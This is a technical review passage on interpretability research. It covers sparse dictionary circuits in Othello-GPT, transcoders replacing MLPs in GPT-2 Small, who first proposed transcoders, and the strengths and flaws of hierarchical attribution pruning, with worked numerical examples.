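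### Why a head attends to the opponent's moves

Nanda et al. had already seen heads that attend only to one player's moves. He et al. decomposed attention scores to find out why head 0 of layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. They ranked the pairs of features that contributed to a high score from token 14 to token 13. At token 13, the main features were the position embedding, L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate a white move. At token 14, they were the position embedding and L0A195, which both indicate a black move. The head therefore responds to a combination of colours. A move's position in the sequence nearly determines its colour, since the players alternate except when one misses a turn.

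This explains one high score. The head's pattern also depends on low scores for the player's own moves, and the paper doesn't decompose any of those. Still, the same features could plausibly account for both the high and low scores, and the team describes the behaviour as fairly universal for this head, unlike their other two examples.

### Detecting a flip

The third circuit explains one of the inputs to the first, L1M379, which indicates, among other things, that white has just flipped a black piece. The model can't determine this from the last move alone, so it has to combine information about at least three tiles in a line: white's new piece, the black piece and another white piece beyond it.

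Approximate Direct Contribution gave the largest credits to three features of the layer 0 attention output. Each retrieves the piece played at one of moves 6, 7 and 8, and the three pieces lie in a line. The attention heads also add information about whose piece each one is, so together the features encode white, black, white. He and colleagues conclude that the MLP acts as an AND gate, which activates L1M379 when all three are present.

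The rules of Othello make this plausible, but the three credits don't prove it, because they could look the same if the MLP only added its inputs. Removing one input at a time would help tell the two apart, but the team reports no such test for this circuit. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on the original, larger model that offers some independent support. That work found a neuron in the same MLP layer that fires after a move traps discs and updates the model's representation of the board to flip them.

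Heads 6 and 7 both contributed to one of the three attention features, L0A629, while the other two features came from head 7 alone. He and colleagues present this as a case of attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model can spread a feature over several heads, much as it spreads features over neurons. If the hypothesis is right, studying heads one at a time will miss some of what attention does. This was an early observation of the effect in a trained model, and the team later developed Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, to separate such features.

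The evidence here for attention superposition is suggestive at most. Head 7 contributes to several features and L0A629 draws on several heads, as the hypothesis predicts. But two heads that do the same job redundantly would look similar, and the evidence comes from one feature on one input. In the first circuit, the team looked for attention superposition and found no significant sign of it.

### How good were the dictionaries?

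He et al. analyzed particular inputs and don't claim a general account of Othello-GPT. They chose to present "representative cases with clean structures", so the three circuits show that the method can produce readable explanations, but not how often it does.

The dictionaries are a more basic problem. Most of their features were dead, leaving only about 256 live ones in each. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active features came close to 128, the number of dimensions, so roughly half the live features must have been active at once in the densest layers. Any 128 independent directions can reconstruct a 128-dimensional vector exactly, so near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that these dictionaries found the model's real features.

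The team puts this density down mainly to Othello, where describing the board takes many features at once, and partly to imperfect training. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies a model that also has 6 layers and 128 dimensions but plays on a 6-by-6 board. Zhang trained larger dictionaries of 8,192 features, both transcoders on the MLPs and SAEs on the residual stream. In layers 0 to 4, an average of 10 to 45 features were active, and the model remained almost as accurate as before. In layer 5, the average rose to 228 for the transcoder and 256 for the SAE. The smaller board makes the task easier, but these results suggest that much of the density in the earlier layers of the Fudan dictionaries came from their training, while the last layer may really be dense.

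Zhang's results also make the dead features look less serious. Over 93% of the features in Zhang's layer 0 transcoder were dead, and Zhang regards a high share of dead features as a sign that the dictionary has settled on a compact set. But the transcoder still had 543 live features, about twice as many as the Fudan dictionaries, even though the board was smaller.

### Do dictionaries find what probes find?

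The claim that dictionaries recover all known types of feature would hold even if they missed many individual features. Finding features for a few squares is enough to recover the type "this square holds my piece", whereas a probe can decode the state of all 64 squares.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues measured the difference on the original Othello-GPT in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). They trained over 500 SAEs on its residual stream and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage finds the single feature that best predicts each possible fact about a square, such as "e-2 holds my piece", and averages the scores. Board reconstruction combines all features that predict some fact with at least 95% precision. Both use the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

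| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries thus contained most of the board, but often not as one feature per square. L2A474, for example, is active only when six tiles have a certain arrangement. It reliably indicates the state of each of those tiles, which helps reconstruction. But it is inactive when a tile has the same state without the rest of the arrangement, so it does badly on coverage.

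The coverage score also understates the dictionaries' performance. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring program divides by 192 facts although only 128 can count, so an Othello dictionary can score at most 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same problem, the corrected score is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so it must have been calculated differently.

What dictionary learning finds in Othello-GPT also depends heavily on the type of dictionary. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs with similar numbers of active features and found reconstruction scores ranging from 0.464 to 0.938.

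Dictionaries have also revealed types of features that He and colleagues didn't list. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found features for board edges in early layers and for changes to tiles in deeper ones. According to Zhang, it also found features for tile stability. The paper concluded that SAEs give more robust and better separated features than linear probes, which mainly find what is useful for classification.

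Circuit tracing also requires features that are interpretable throughout the model. Zhang tested this by fitting decision trees that used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when each feature is active. Simple rules explained 58.1% of features almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the layer 0 transcoder, but only 10.4% in layer 2 and 1.8% in layer 5. Some features may have scored lower only because the list lacked a suitable fact, and 70.8% of layer 5 features still scored above 0.90, though mostly with trees too complex to read easily. Zhang concluded that complete circuit tracing was not yet possible in this model. All three Fudan circuits lie in layers 0 to 2, where features are easiest to interpret, while the failed attribution of L4M319 was in layer 4.

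Zhang cites work that describes Othello-GPT's overall computation as "a bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules rather than one general procedure for updating the board. On this view, the flip detector behind L1M379 would be one of a great many, each for its own part of the board, and understanding one would help little in understanding the others.

Zhang also tested directly whether features like these affect the model's predictions, although only in a single game. In layer 0, Zhang swapped the activations of two features, turning off the one for the actual last move and turning on the one for another move. The probability of the one move that would be legal only after the substituted move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, Zhang switched off nine features for an opponent's piece on one square, and the probability of a move that was legal only without that piece rose from 0.02% to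 7.37%. The same kind of intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information or later layers restored it.

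## May 2024: replacing the MLP with a transcoder in GPT-2

Approximate Direct Contribution keeps the original MLP and holds its gates fixed. Three months later, Ge and colleagues instead replaced each of the 12 MLPs in GPT-2 Small with a sparse network trained to imitate it, now called a transcoder, and traced features through the transcoders. This method divides credit exactly for the transcoder's output, but that output only approximates the MLP's.

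GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that a dictionary feature is typically a combination of many neurons, while the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The path from one upstream feature to one MLP feature therefore runs through thousands of neurons, each acting as a gate. Approximate Direct Contribution can multiply through these gates, but it can't explain why they are open or closed, because single neurons seldom have a clear meaning.

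### From autoencoder to transcoder

Let $x$ be the residual stream that the MLP reads and $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ its output. An SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder differ only in what the encoder reads:

| | SAE on the MLP's output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,y + b_E)$ | $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$ |
| Prediction | $\hat y = W_D f$ | $\hat y = W_D f$ |
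| Loss | $\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$ | $\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$ |

The SAE breaks the MLP's output $y$ into features, which shows what the output contains but not how the MLP produced it. The transcoder computes its features directly from the MLP's input $x$, so it can replace the MLP. Like the MLP, it has one hidden layer, but that layer is eight times as wide (24,576 features instead of 3,072 neurons), and fewer than a hundred of its features are active on a typical token.

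Attention layers don't need a transcoder because their output is linear in the residual stream once the attention pattern is fixed. The team therefore trained ordinary SAEs on the attention outputs, as in the Othello work.

### Why this ReLU is acceptable

Take a transcoder feature $u$ with encoder row $e_u$ and bias $b_u$. If we write the residual stream as a sum of upstream features, the activation before the ReLU is

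$$\tilde f_u = e_u^{\top}x + b_u = \sum_k f_k\,\big(e_u^{\top}d_k\big) + r_u + b_u$$

where $r_u$ is what the encoder picks up from the position embedding and the errors of earlier dictionaries. LayerNorm is left out for the moment. Upstream feature $k$ contributes $f_k\,(e_u^{\top}d_k)$, a single dot product multiplied by an activation. The MLP's two weight matrices and its 3,072 gates no longer appear, so there is nothing for Approximate Direct Contribution to approximate.

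The transcoder still has a ReLU, which is as nonlinear as any other. Ge and colleagues answer this with a thought experiment. Delete every feature that is inactive on the current input. The transcoder's output stays the same, because inactive features add nothing to it, and what remains is linear. They concede that one could play the same trick on an MLP. (It would work exactly for ReLU neurons. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU, which almost never outputs exactly zero, so there would be little to delete.)

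Each gate in a transcoder belongs to a feature, so an open gate might mean "this text is inside square brackets", whereas a list of open neuron gates in an MLP explains little. The gate is also the last step in computing the feature. Everything before it is a plain sum, so we can identify which terms pushed the sum above zero.

The strength of this defence depends on how interpretable the features are. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, examined the first 30 live features of a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found a pattern in the strongest activations of all but one. Five responded to a single token, four to forms of a single verb, and 20 to more complex patterns. The check was informal, used no outside raters and covered only one layer. As with the Othello interpretations, a feature's strongest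 activations may not resemble its weaker ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their own features are interpretable.

### Edge invariance

In the formula above, the factor $e_u^{\top}d_k$ depends only on the weights of the two dictionaries, so the connection, or edge, between two features is invariant, meaning its weight is the same on every input.

Suppose an upstream feature has activation 2 and its connection to feature $u$ has weight 0.7, so it contributes $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$. A second upstream feature suppresses $u$ and contributes −0.5, and the encoder bias is −0.2. The total is 0.7, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and $u$ has an activation of 0.7. On another input, the weight is still 0.7, but the first upstream feature might have an activation of only 1. If nothing else changes, that feature contributes 0.7, the total is 0 and $u$ stays off.

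Under Approximate Direct Contribution, the weight could also change with the input. With a transcoder, one can calculate the weight without running the model, and list the upstream features that would raise or lower $u$ if they were active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* likewise separates the activation, which depends on the input, from the weight, which doesn't.

LayerNorm complicates this, because the standard deviation $s$ that it divides by varies from token to token. The contribution is really

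$$\frac{f_k\,\big(e_u^{\top}d_k\big)}{s}$$

with the fixed parts of LayerNorm absorbed into $e_u$. If the 0.7 in the example applies when $s = 1$, the effective weight at a token with $s = 2$ is 0.35. The two upstream contributions shrink to 0.7 and −0.25, while the bias remains −0.2, so $u$ has an activation of 0.25 instead of 0.7.

However, all the upstream features at a token share the same $s$, so LayerNorm can't turn a supporting feature into a suppressing one or change the features' relative strengths. It only changes their strength relative to the bias.

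Connections through an attention layer vary more, because their weights also contain the attention weight $A_{ij}$, which can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when the wording changes.

### What "strictly linear" covers

According to the first version of the paper, the attention and transcoder circuits "strictly form a Linear Computation Graph" on a given input. Each node of this graph is an active feature, and its activation is a weighted sum of the nodes that feed into it:

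$$a_u = \sum_{v\to u} k_{v,u}\,a_v$$

The formula has no bias term, so one has to count the encoder bias as an extra node with a constant value. With that addition, the claim is correct under four conditions:

- The attention patterns are constants taken from the actual run. The team analyzes the attention scores separately, and says openly that this doesn't interpret a head as a whole.
- The LayerNorm scales are constants too.
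- The set of active features is the one found on this input.
- A transcoder stands in for each MLP, and its output differs from the MLP's by an error term.

The third condition limits what we can infer from a contribution about interventions. In the example with $s = 1$, the upstream feature contributes 1.4 to a feature whose activation is 0.7. If we remove it, the total is $-0.5 - 0.2 = -0.7$, the ReLU outputs 0, and the activation falls by 0.7, half the contribution. According to the paper's abstract, the method gives the causal effect of each node without linear approximation. This holds for the linear graph, in which nothing switches on or off, but not for actually removing a feature, even if the transcoder is perfect.

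The graph also leaves out features that are off. Suppose a feature would have an activation of 1, but an upstream feature contributes −3 and silences it. The silenced feature isn't a node, so the graph doesn't show the suppression, even if the model's answer depends on it. Approximate Direct Contribution had the same problem with silenced neurons. With the transcoder, the problem applies to features instead, but it at least no longer distorts the credit for active features.

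The fourth condition is the method's drawback. Approximate Direct Contribution uses an approximate rule to split the real MLP's output, while the graph splits an approximate output exactly. The graph's advantage is that its approximation error can be measured directly, as the difference between $y$ and $\hat y$. Adding this difference back as a constant restores the model's real activations, but the graph can't trace the constant any further.

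Linearity alone doesn't make a graph informative. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues consider any layer that one can write as

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b$$

where the matrix $W(x)$ itself depends on the input. Take $W(x)$ from the actual run, treat it as a constant, and each part $v$ of the input contributes exactly $W(x)\,v$. An ordinary MLP also fits this form, apart from its biases, with

$$W(x) = W_{out}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(W_{in}x)\big)\,W_{in}$$

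and freezing this matrix gives Approximate Direct Contribution. The team admits that such a split is "nothing but trivial" unless one also explains how the input determines $W(x)$, or shows that $W(x)$ hardly varies.

The main argument for transcoders is therefore that they make $W(x)$ easier to explain. For an attention layer, $W(x)$ contains the attention pattern, which the QK circuit explains in part. For a transcoder, it depends on which features are active, and one can trace each active feature back in the same way. For the original MLP, it depends on thousands of neurons, most of which are hard to interpret. Calling the graph strictly linear emphasizes a less important advantage, since the earlier method was also linear once its gates were frozen.

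### Training the dictionaries

The team trained 12 transcoders, 12 attention SAEs and 24 residual stream SAEs. Each dictionary started with 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the activations, compared with eight in Othello-GPT. The team trained them on 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using only the first 256 tokens of each text.

Training each dictionary took 20 hours on one A100 GPU, or about 480 GPU-hours for all 24 transcoders and attention SAEs. Once they are trained, computing a graph takes only one forward and one backward pass. Patching whole heads requires no training but many passes for each question. Patching dictionary features requires both the training and the many passes.

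The team trained without a decoder bias, a constant vector that many SAEs add to their output. In Othello-GPT, such biases had been the main contributors to L4M319, which left its activation unexplained. Without the bias, features must produce any constant part of a layer's output. This removes the unhelpful constant from the graph, but it may also encourage features that are active on almost every token and mean little.

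After training, the team discarded features that were too rare or too weak, including every feature active on fewer than one token in a million. They thought these rare features respond to specific tokens in specific contexts and are too trivial to help with understanding. Removing them makes graphs easier to read, but a feature for an uncommon name or technical term could also fall below the threshold, and its contribution would then become part of the error.

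The sparsity penalty creates another problem, because it makes activations too small. Consider a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of $g$. The loss is

$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = g - \lambda/2$, so training settles on a value below the true one. For circuit tracing, this means contributions that are too small and larger errors. The team therefore retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature with the penalty switched off. They kept the encoder fixed, so the same features remained active on each input.

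### How well the dictionaries fit GPT-2

The transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with an average of 20 to 95 features active per token. The attention SAEs explain between 69% and 92%, with 23 to 127 active. The results for five of the 12 layers give an idea of the pattern:

| Layer | Transcoder: variance explained | Active features | Loss recovered | Attention SAE: variance explained | Active features | Loss recovered |
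|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 20 | 99.7% | 92% | 30 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77% | 57 | 83% | 69% | 54 | 87% |
| 6 | 73% | 90 | 83% | 77% | 101 | 94% |
| 9 | 76% | 90 | 82% | 82% | 108 | 90% |
| 11 | 80% | 79 | 77% | 85% | 23 | 85% |

"Loss recovered" compares the model's prediction loss in three cases: with the original layer output, with the dictionary's version, and with the output ablated. A score of 100% means the dictionary does as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than ablation.

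Relative to the number of dimensions, these dictionaries are far sparser than the Othello ones, and even the densest has only 127 active features for 768 dimensions. This largely addresses Anthropic's complaint about the earlier paper, but the reconstruction is worse. The transcoders in GPT-2's middle layers fail to explain about a quarter of the variance.

The loss scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much ablation increases the loss. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that replacing the MLP's output with its average hardly increased it. They suspect that GPT-2's training with dropout left it with backup circuits. If ablating the other middle layers also has little effect, a score of about 80% there means that the transcoder recovers most of a small loss, which is a weak test of whether it computes what the MLP computes.

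All these figures also come from replacing one layer at a time, whereas a graph passes through many dictionaries in succession. Ge and colleagues give no figure for replacing all layers together, but Dunefsky and colleagues give one for their own 12 transcoders on the same model. Replacing all the MLPs at once raised the average loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats (a unit of prediction error). This nearly doubles the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Keeping the original MLPs in layers 0 and 11 gave a loss of 4.06.

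The Fudan transcoders might do somewhat better or worse, since the two groups trained their transcoders separately. But the gap is large enough to show that good scores for single layers don't guarantee a good replacement for the whole model. Researchers returned to this question in 2025 and 2026 to test whether transcoder graphs describe the original model's computation.

The more encouraging result is that transcoders don't seem to fit worse than SAEs. The first version of the Fudan paper reports that transcoders had both better reconstruction and better sparsity than SAEs on the MLP outputs in 8 of the 12 layers. This is surprising because an SAE only has to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

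Dunefsky and colleagues trained eight SAEs and eight transcoders on layer 8 with different sparsity penalties. They were also surprised to find nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss for both, with transcoders slightly ahead. Varying the penalty makes this a fairer comparison than a single pair per layer, though it covers only one layer. The two results suggest that replacing the SAE with a transcoder worsens the fit little, if at all. The transcoder also gives the researcher a path through the MLP, which the SAE doesn't.

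### Where the transcoder came from

The earliest known version of the transcoder, which predates Ge and colleagues' work, is in *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, a post that Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller had published by December 2023. At Max Li's suggestion, they had experimented with "MLP stretchers", sparse dictionaries that read an MLP's input and predict its output. The idea was that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so one could look for them by training a much wider MLP. The results seemed decent, but Marks and Mueller didn't pursue them.

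In January 2024, Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah described the same device in "Predicting Future Activations", a short note in Anthropic's monthly update. They couldn't yet tell whether its features were better or worse than those of SAEs. But they saw a major benefit for circuit analysis, because its input and output weights both connect directly to the residual stream, so the linear analysis of Elhage and colleagues extends to MLP features. This is also the central argument of the Fudan paper, which appeared four months later. They also mentioned early experiments with a sparse replacement for attention.

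Dunefsky and colleagues published their post on 30 April 2024, with a transcoder for every layer of GPT-2 Small and a method for tracing circuits through them. They had picked up the word "transcoder" at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and didn't know who had coined it. The Fudan paper followed in May and used the same model and the same device, under the name "skip SAE". On 17 June, Dunefsky and colleagues released their full paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, which credits Li and Templeton and their colleagues with proposing the idea but says they didn't explore it.

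Ge and colleagues at Fudan then adopted the common name, "transcoder", in the version of their paper for an ICML 2024 workshop and in the revision of 21 July. The revision still presents transcoders as the team's own new method, and cites neither Anthropic's note nor the work of Dunefsky and colleagues.

The Fudan team probably had its project well under way when the April post appeared, since the May paper followed only weeks later and required hundreds of GPU-hours of training. It is less clear whether they knew of Anthropic's note. They trained their dictionaries with "ghost gradients", a technique for reviving dead features that Anthropic had introduced in the same January update, but they could have learned of it elsewhere. Either way, the earlier groups deserve credit for the idea, which Ge and colleagues combined with attention SAEs and a new way of pruning the graph.

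The old name, "skip SAE", can still be confused with "skip transcoder", a later and different device. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from its input to its output, which the skip SAE of May 2024 didn't have.

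## Hierarchical attribution: pruning during the backward pass

About 1,850 features are active on an average token across the 24 transcoders and attention SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained. The graph for a 14-token prompt such as the Mary and John sentence therefore has about 26,000 nodes, too many to read. The team inspects direct contributions by hand in small graphs and uses hierarchical attribution for larger ones. This algorithm removes unimportant features while it is still computing the importance of the rest.

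### Nodes, leaves and scores

As in the previous section, a node $v$ is an active feature with activation $a_v$, and an edge from $v$ to $u$ adds $k_{v,u}\,a_v$ to $u$. The root $t$ is the logit or the feature in the middle of the model that the researcher wants to explain.

Nodes with no incoming edges are leaves. Word embedding features and the position embedding are *interpretable* leaves because they represent the prompt's tokens and their positions. The dictionaries' error terms are *uninterpretable* leaves. They influence later features, but they have no known meaning and can't be traced further back in the graph.

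The attribution score of a node is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the root:

$$\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

In a linear graph, this is the total amount that $v$ adds to the root along all routes, whereas a direct contribution covers only a single layer. Some leaves, such as the position embedding and the error terms, are whole vectors, and the score of each is its dot product with the gradient. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, likewise gives each error term a single number.

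### The algorithm

Standard attribution finishes the backward pass, then removes every node whose score is below a threshold $\tau$. But a node may owe its high score to a route through another node that falls below the threshold. Hierarchical attribution avoids this by cutting nodes during the pass:

1. Order the nodes so that each one comes after all the nodes it feeds into. The root comes first.
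2. Give the root a gradient of 1.
3. For the next node $v$, add up the gradients of the nodes it feeds into, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge: $g_v = \sum_u k_{v,u}\,g_u$.
4. If $g_v\,a_v < \tau$, set the node's gradient and score to zero.
5. Otherwise, keep the node and record $g_v\,a_v$ as its score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for all remaining nodes. The circuit consists of the root, the nodes kept and the edges between them.

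A node with a gradient of zero passes nothing back, so the nodes that feed into it get no credit through it.

As an example, let the threshold be 1 and let all four leaves, $x$, $y$, $w$ and $z$, have an activation of 1:

$$t = m + n, \qquad m = 3x + y, \qquad n = 2w - 1.5z$$

Then $m$ is 4, $n$ is 0.5 and the root is 4.5.

| Node | Standard attribution | Hierarchical attribution |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 4, kept | 4, kept |
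| $n$ | 0.5, removed | 0.5, removed |
| $x$ | 3, kept | 3, kept |
| $y$ | 1, kept | 1, kept |
| $w$ | 2, kept | 0, removed |
| $z$ | −1.5, removed | 0, removed |

Standard attribution prunes $n$ but keeps $w$, even though $w$'s only route to the root runs through $n$. The scores of the leaves it keeps add up to 6, which is more than the root's value. Hierarchical attribution prunes $n$ first, which removes $w$ too, and the scores of the remaining leaves add up to 4 of the original 4.5.

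A simpler way to handle dead ends like $w$ is to remove them after pruning. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes edges by size and then discards every node that no longer connects to the output. This would remove $w$ here, but it doesn't correct the scores of nodes that have lost only some of their routes. If $w$ also fed $m$ with a weight of 0.5, its standard score would be 2.5, and this method would keep it because it would still be connected. Hierarchical attribution would count only the 0.5 that still reaches the root, and remove it.

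Hierarchical attribution's scores depend on the threshold, so it needs a new backward pass for each one, while standard attribution can reuse one set of scores for any threshold. The extra backward passes still take little compute compared with patching thousands of features.

The example also shows a weakness of both methods, which can remove strong influences that happen to balance. Node $n$ has a low score only because $w$ and $z$ nearly cancel on this input. On a prompt without $z$, $n$ would be 2 and both methods would keep it.

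### Why the leaves add up to the root

To evaluate a pruned graph, Ge et al. add up the scores of its leaves. They justify this with a theorem: the value of the root equals the sum of the attribution scores of all the leaves,

$$a_t = \sum_{v\ \text{a leaf}} \mathrm{attr}_{v,t}$$

The proof is short. Every node that isn't a leaf is a weighted sum of the nodes that feed into it. Start at the root and replace each such node with its sum. The graph has no loops, so this ends with an expression that contains only leaves:

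$$a_t = \sum_{v\ \text{a leaf}} a_v \Big(\sum_{\text{routes } v \to t}\ \prod_{\text{edges on the route}} k\Big)$$

By the chain rule, the factor in brackets is the gradient of the root with respect to $a_v$, so each term is the attribution score of a leaf. In the example, the scores of the four leaves in the full graph sum to $3 + 1 + 2 - 1.5 = 4.5$. The sum includes only leaves because the score of $m$ already includes those of $x$ and $y$.

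The same argument applies after pruning, with the sum running over the routes that remain. It also shows exactly what pruning does to the total. When the algorithm reaches a node, everything upstream of it is still intact, so cutting it lowers the root by its current score:

$$\text{pruned total} = a_t - \sum_{v\ \text{cut}} g_v\,a_v$$

where $g_v$ is the gradient just before the cut. Cutting $n$ cost 0.5, and cutting $w$ and $z$ afterwards cost nothing.

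It remains ambiguous which nodes count as leaves after pruning. Suppose a feature with a score of 4 gets 0.4 from each of ten leaves. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm keeps the feature but removes everything that feeds into it, so the feature has no incoming edges in the pruned graph. If it now counts as a leaf, the total includes its full score of 4, although the graph no longer shows where it came from. If only the original leaves count, as in the formula above, the total is 0. The rest of this section uses the formula, which is the stricter choice.

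### Biases, gates and silenced features

The theorem holds only if the leaves include the encoder biases, but the paper's formula for a node omits them. The feature from the previous section has contributions of 1.4 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.2, so omitting the bias would give 0.9 instead of 0.7. In the paper's appendix on direct contributions, each bias contributes its own value, which is the right correction here too. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* also treats constant bias vectors as leaves.

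The general result is older than transcoders. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient multiplied by its input. With biases, one has to add a second term:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f^{\top} x + \nabla_b f^{\top} b$$

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked this identity numerically and found that it held to within rounding error, about $6 \times 10^{-16}$.

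Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that scores for the inputs alone can't, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear function that applies around the current input. This is because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, its weights and its bias, so $D$ scores can't describe it fully. They warn that the effect of leaving out the bias, which seems harmless in a linear model, compounds in a network where every neuron has a bias. In the GPT-2 graph, every active feature has an encoder bias, which adds about 1,850 leaves per token.

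The theorem also assumes that pruning leaves the gates unchanged. Suppose a feature receives 0.6 from each of three inputs and has a bias of −1, so its activation is 0.8. If pruning removes two inputs, the sum falls to −0.4. A ReLU would output 0, but the linear graph passes on −0.4. Ge and colleagues include the ReLU when they define the nodes but omit it from the proof. The two versions agree on the full graph, where every node is active by definition, but they can differ once nodes are removed. The leaf sum is therefore the value of the pruned graph with its gates held open, which may differ from what the transcoders would compute from the remaining inputs.

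Because silenced features have no node, the graph can miss what mattered most even when its leaves add up perfectly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for known names suppress the model's "can't answer" features, so when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found this suppression by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

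### What a positive threshold removes

Active features can disappear from the graph if they contribute negatively to the root. The algorithm cuts any node with $g_v\,a_v < \tau$, and $\tau$ must be positive, so it cuts every node with a negative score, no matter how large its effect.

Take a root with one supporting and one suppressing leaf, both with an activation of 1:

$$t = 3x - 2s = 1$$

The leaves $x$ and $s$ have scores 3 and −2, so no positive threshold gives the root's correct value of 1. A threshold up to 3 keeps $x$ and removes $s$, so the pruned graph gives 3. A higher threshold removes both leaves and gives 0.

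This follows from the formula for the pruned total. Cutting a node with a positive score lowers the total by less than $\tau$, so a low threshold keeps each loss small, but cutting a node with a negative score raises the total by the score's full magnitude. Adding the biases as leaves doesn't solve this, because the same test removes negative biases too. For the feature with contributions of 1.4, −0.5 and −0.2, a threshold of 0.1 would leave only the 1.4, which is twice the actual activation.

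A pruned graph can still contain negative edges, because a feature may suppress one node and support the root more strongly through another. But it has no node whose overall effect on the root is negative. Pruning would therefore tend to remove the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found lowering the logit of a model's top answer, at least where the MLPs' features have no stronger positive effect.

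Hierarchical attribution also loses features that help the answer indirectly, by weakening something that suppresses it. Suppose the suppressor in the example is a feature with two inputs, $s = 2p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are both 1. The score of $q$ is $(-2)\times(-1) = 2$, because $q$ lowers $s$ and so raises the root. With a threshold of 1, standard attribution would keep $q$. Hierarchical attribution cuts $s$ before reaching $q$, so $q$ gets a score of zero and drops out, which makes the explanation worse.

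Comparing the absolute value of the score with the threshold would fix most of this problem. In the example, a threshold of 1 would keep $x$, $s$, $p$ and $q$, and the total would be correct. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values when they prune their graphs. Ge et al. could see suppression when they inspected direct contributions by hand, as they did for features that track brackets, so the automatic pruning loses this information, not the linear graph.

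### The comparison on 20 prompts

The paper tests the algorithm quantitatively only once, on 20 prompts from the indirect object task. The team pruned the graphs at 30 thresholds and compared the number of remaining nodes with logit recovery, the share of the logit that the pruned graph accounts for. Hierarchical attribution did better than standard attribution throughout.

Some of this advantage follows from the construction, because standard attribution keeps dead ends such as $w$, which add nodes but pass nothing on to the root. In the worked example, both methods recover 4 of 4.5, but standard attribution uses one more node. The experiment shows that the difference is visible in real graphs, which does not follow from the algorithm alone.

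Hierarchical attribution can also recover more because it overstates a leaf's effect. Suppose a leaf raises the root by 3 through one feature and lowers it by 2.5 through another, so its true effect is 0.5. With a threshold of 1, standard attribution removes the leaf, and the total is 0. Hierarchical attribution removes the suppressing feature first, so the leaf and the root both get a score of 3. If more recovery counts as better, hierarchical attribution ranks higher, although its total is off by 2.5 and standard attribution's by only 0.5.

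Recovery is therefore hard to interpret unless the graph keeps its negative contributions. A value of 100% can mean that the graph contains everything important, or that missing support and missing suppression happen to cancel. Averaging makes this worse, since one prompt at 150% and another at 50% average to 100%. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises the same objection to a benchmark that scores circuits by logit difference, because the score has no upper bound and values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset values below 1 at others. A better measure would be the distance from 100% on each prompt, with positive and negative contributions listed separately.

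A single logit also has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so part of a recovered logit may be unrelated to choosing "Mary" over "John". The difference between the two names' logits avoids this problem, and it could serve as the root just as well because it is linear in the final residual stream once the LayerNorm scale is fixed.

The team's software page, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, describes the method as promising for "industrial sized language models". Twenty prompts of one type on GPT-2 Small are weak evidence for that. The amount of computation scales well, but it is less clear that a threshold finds the right features in a larger model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a model over 70 times the size of GPT-2 Small, found that learning which features to keep worked significantly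 better than thresholding scores from methods such as attribution patching. That result may not apply to hierarchical attribution, which corrects one fault of ordinary thresholding. But any method that tests nodes one at a time can discard many small contributions that are important together.

### Removing the error terms

Before pruning, Ge and colleagues detach every error term because they consider the errors uninterpretable, though they acknowledge that the errors help the model's performance.

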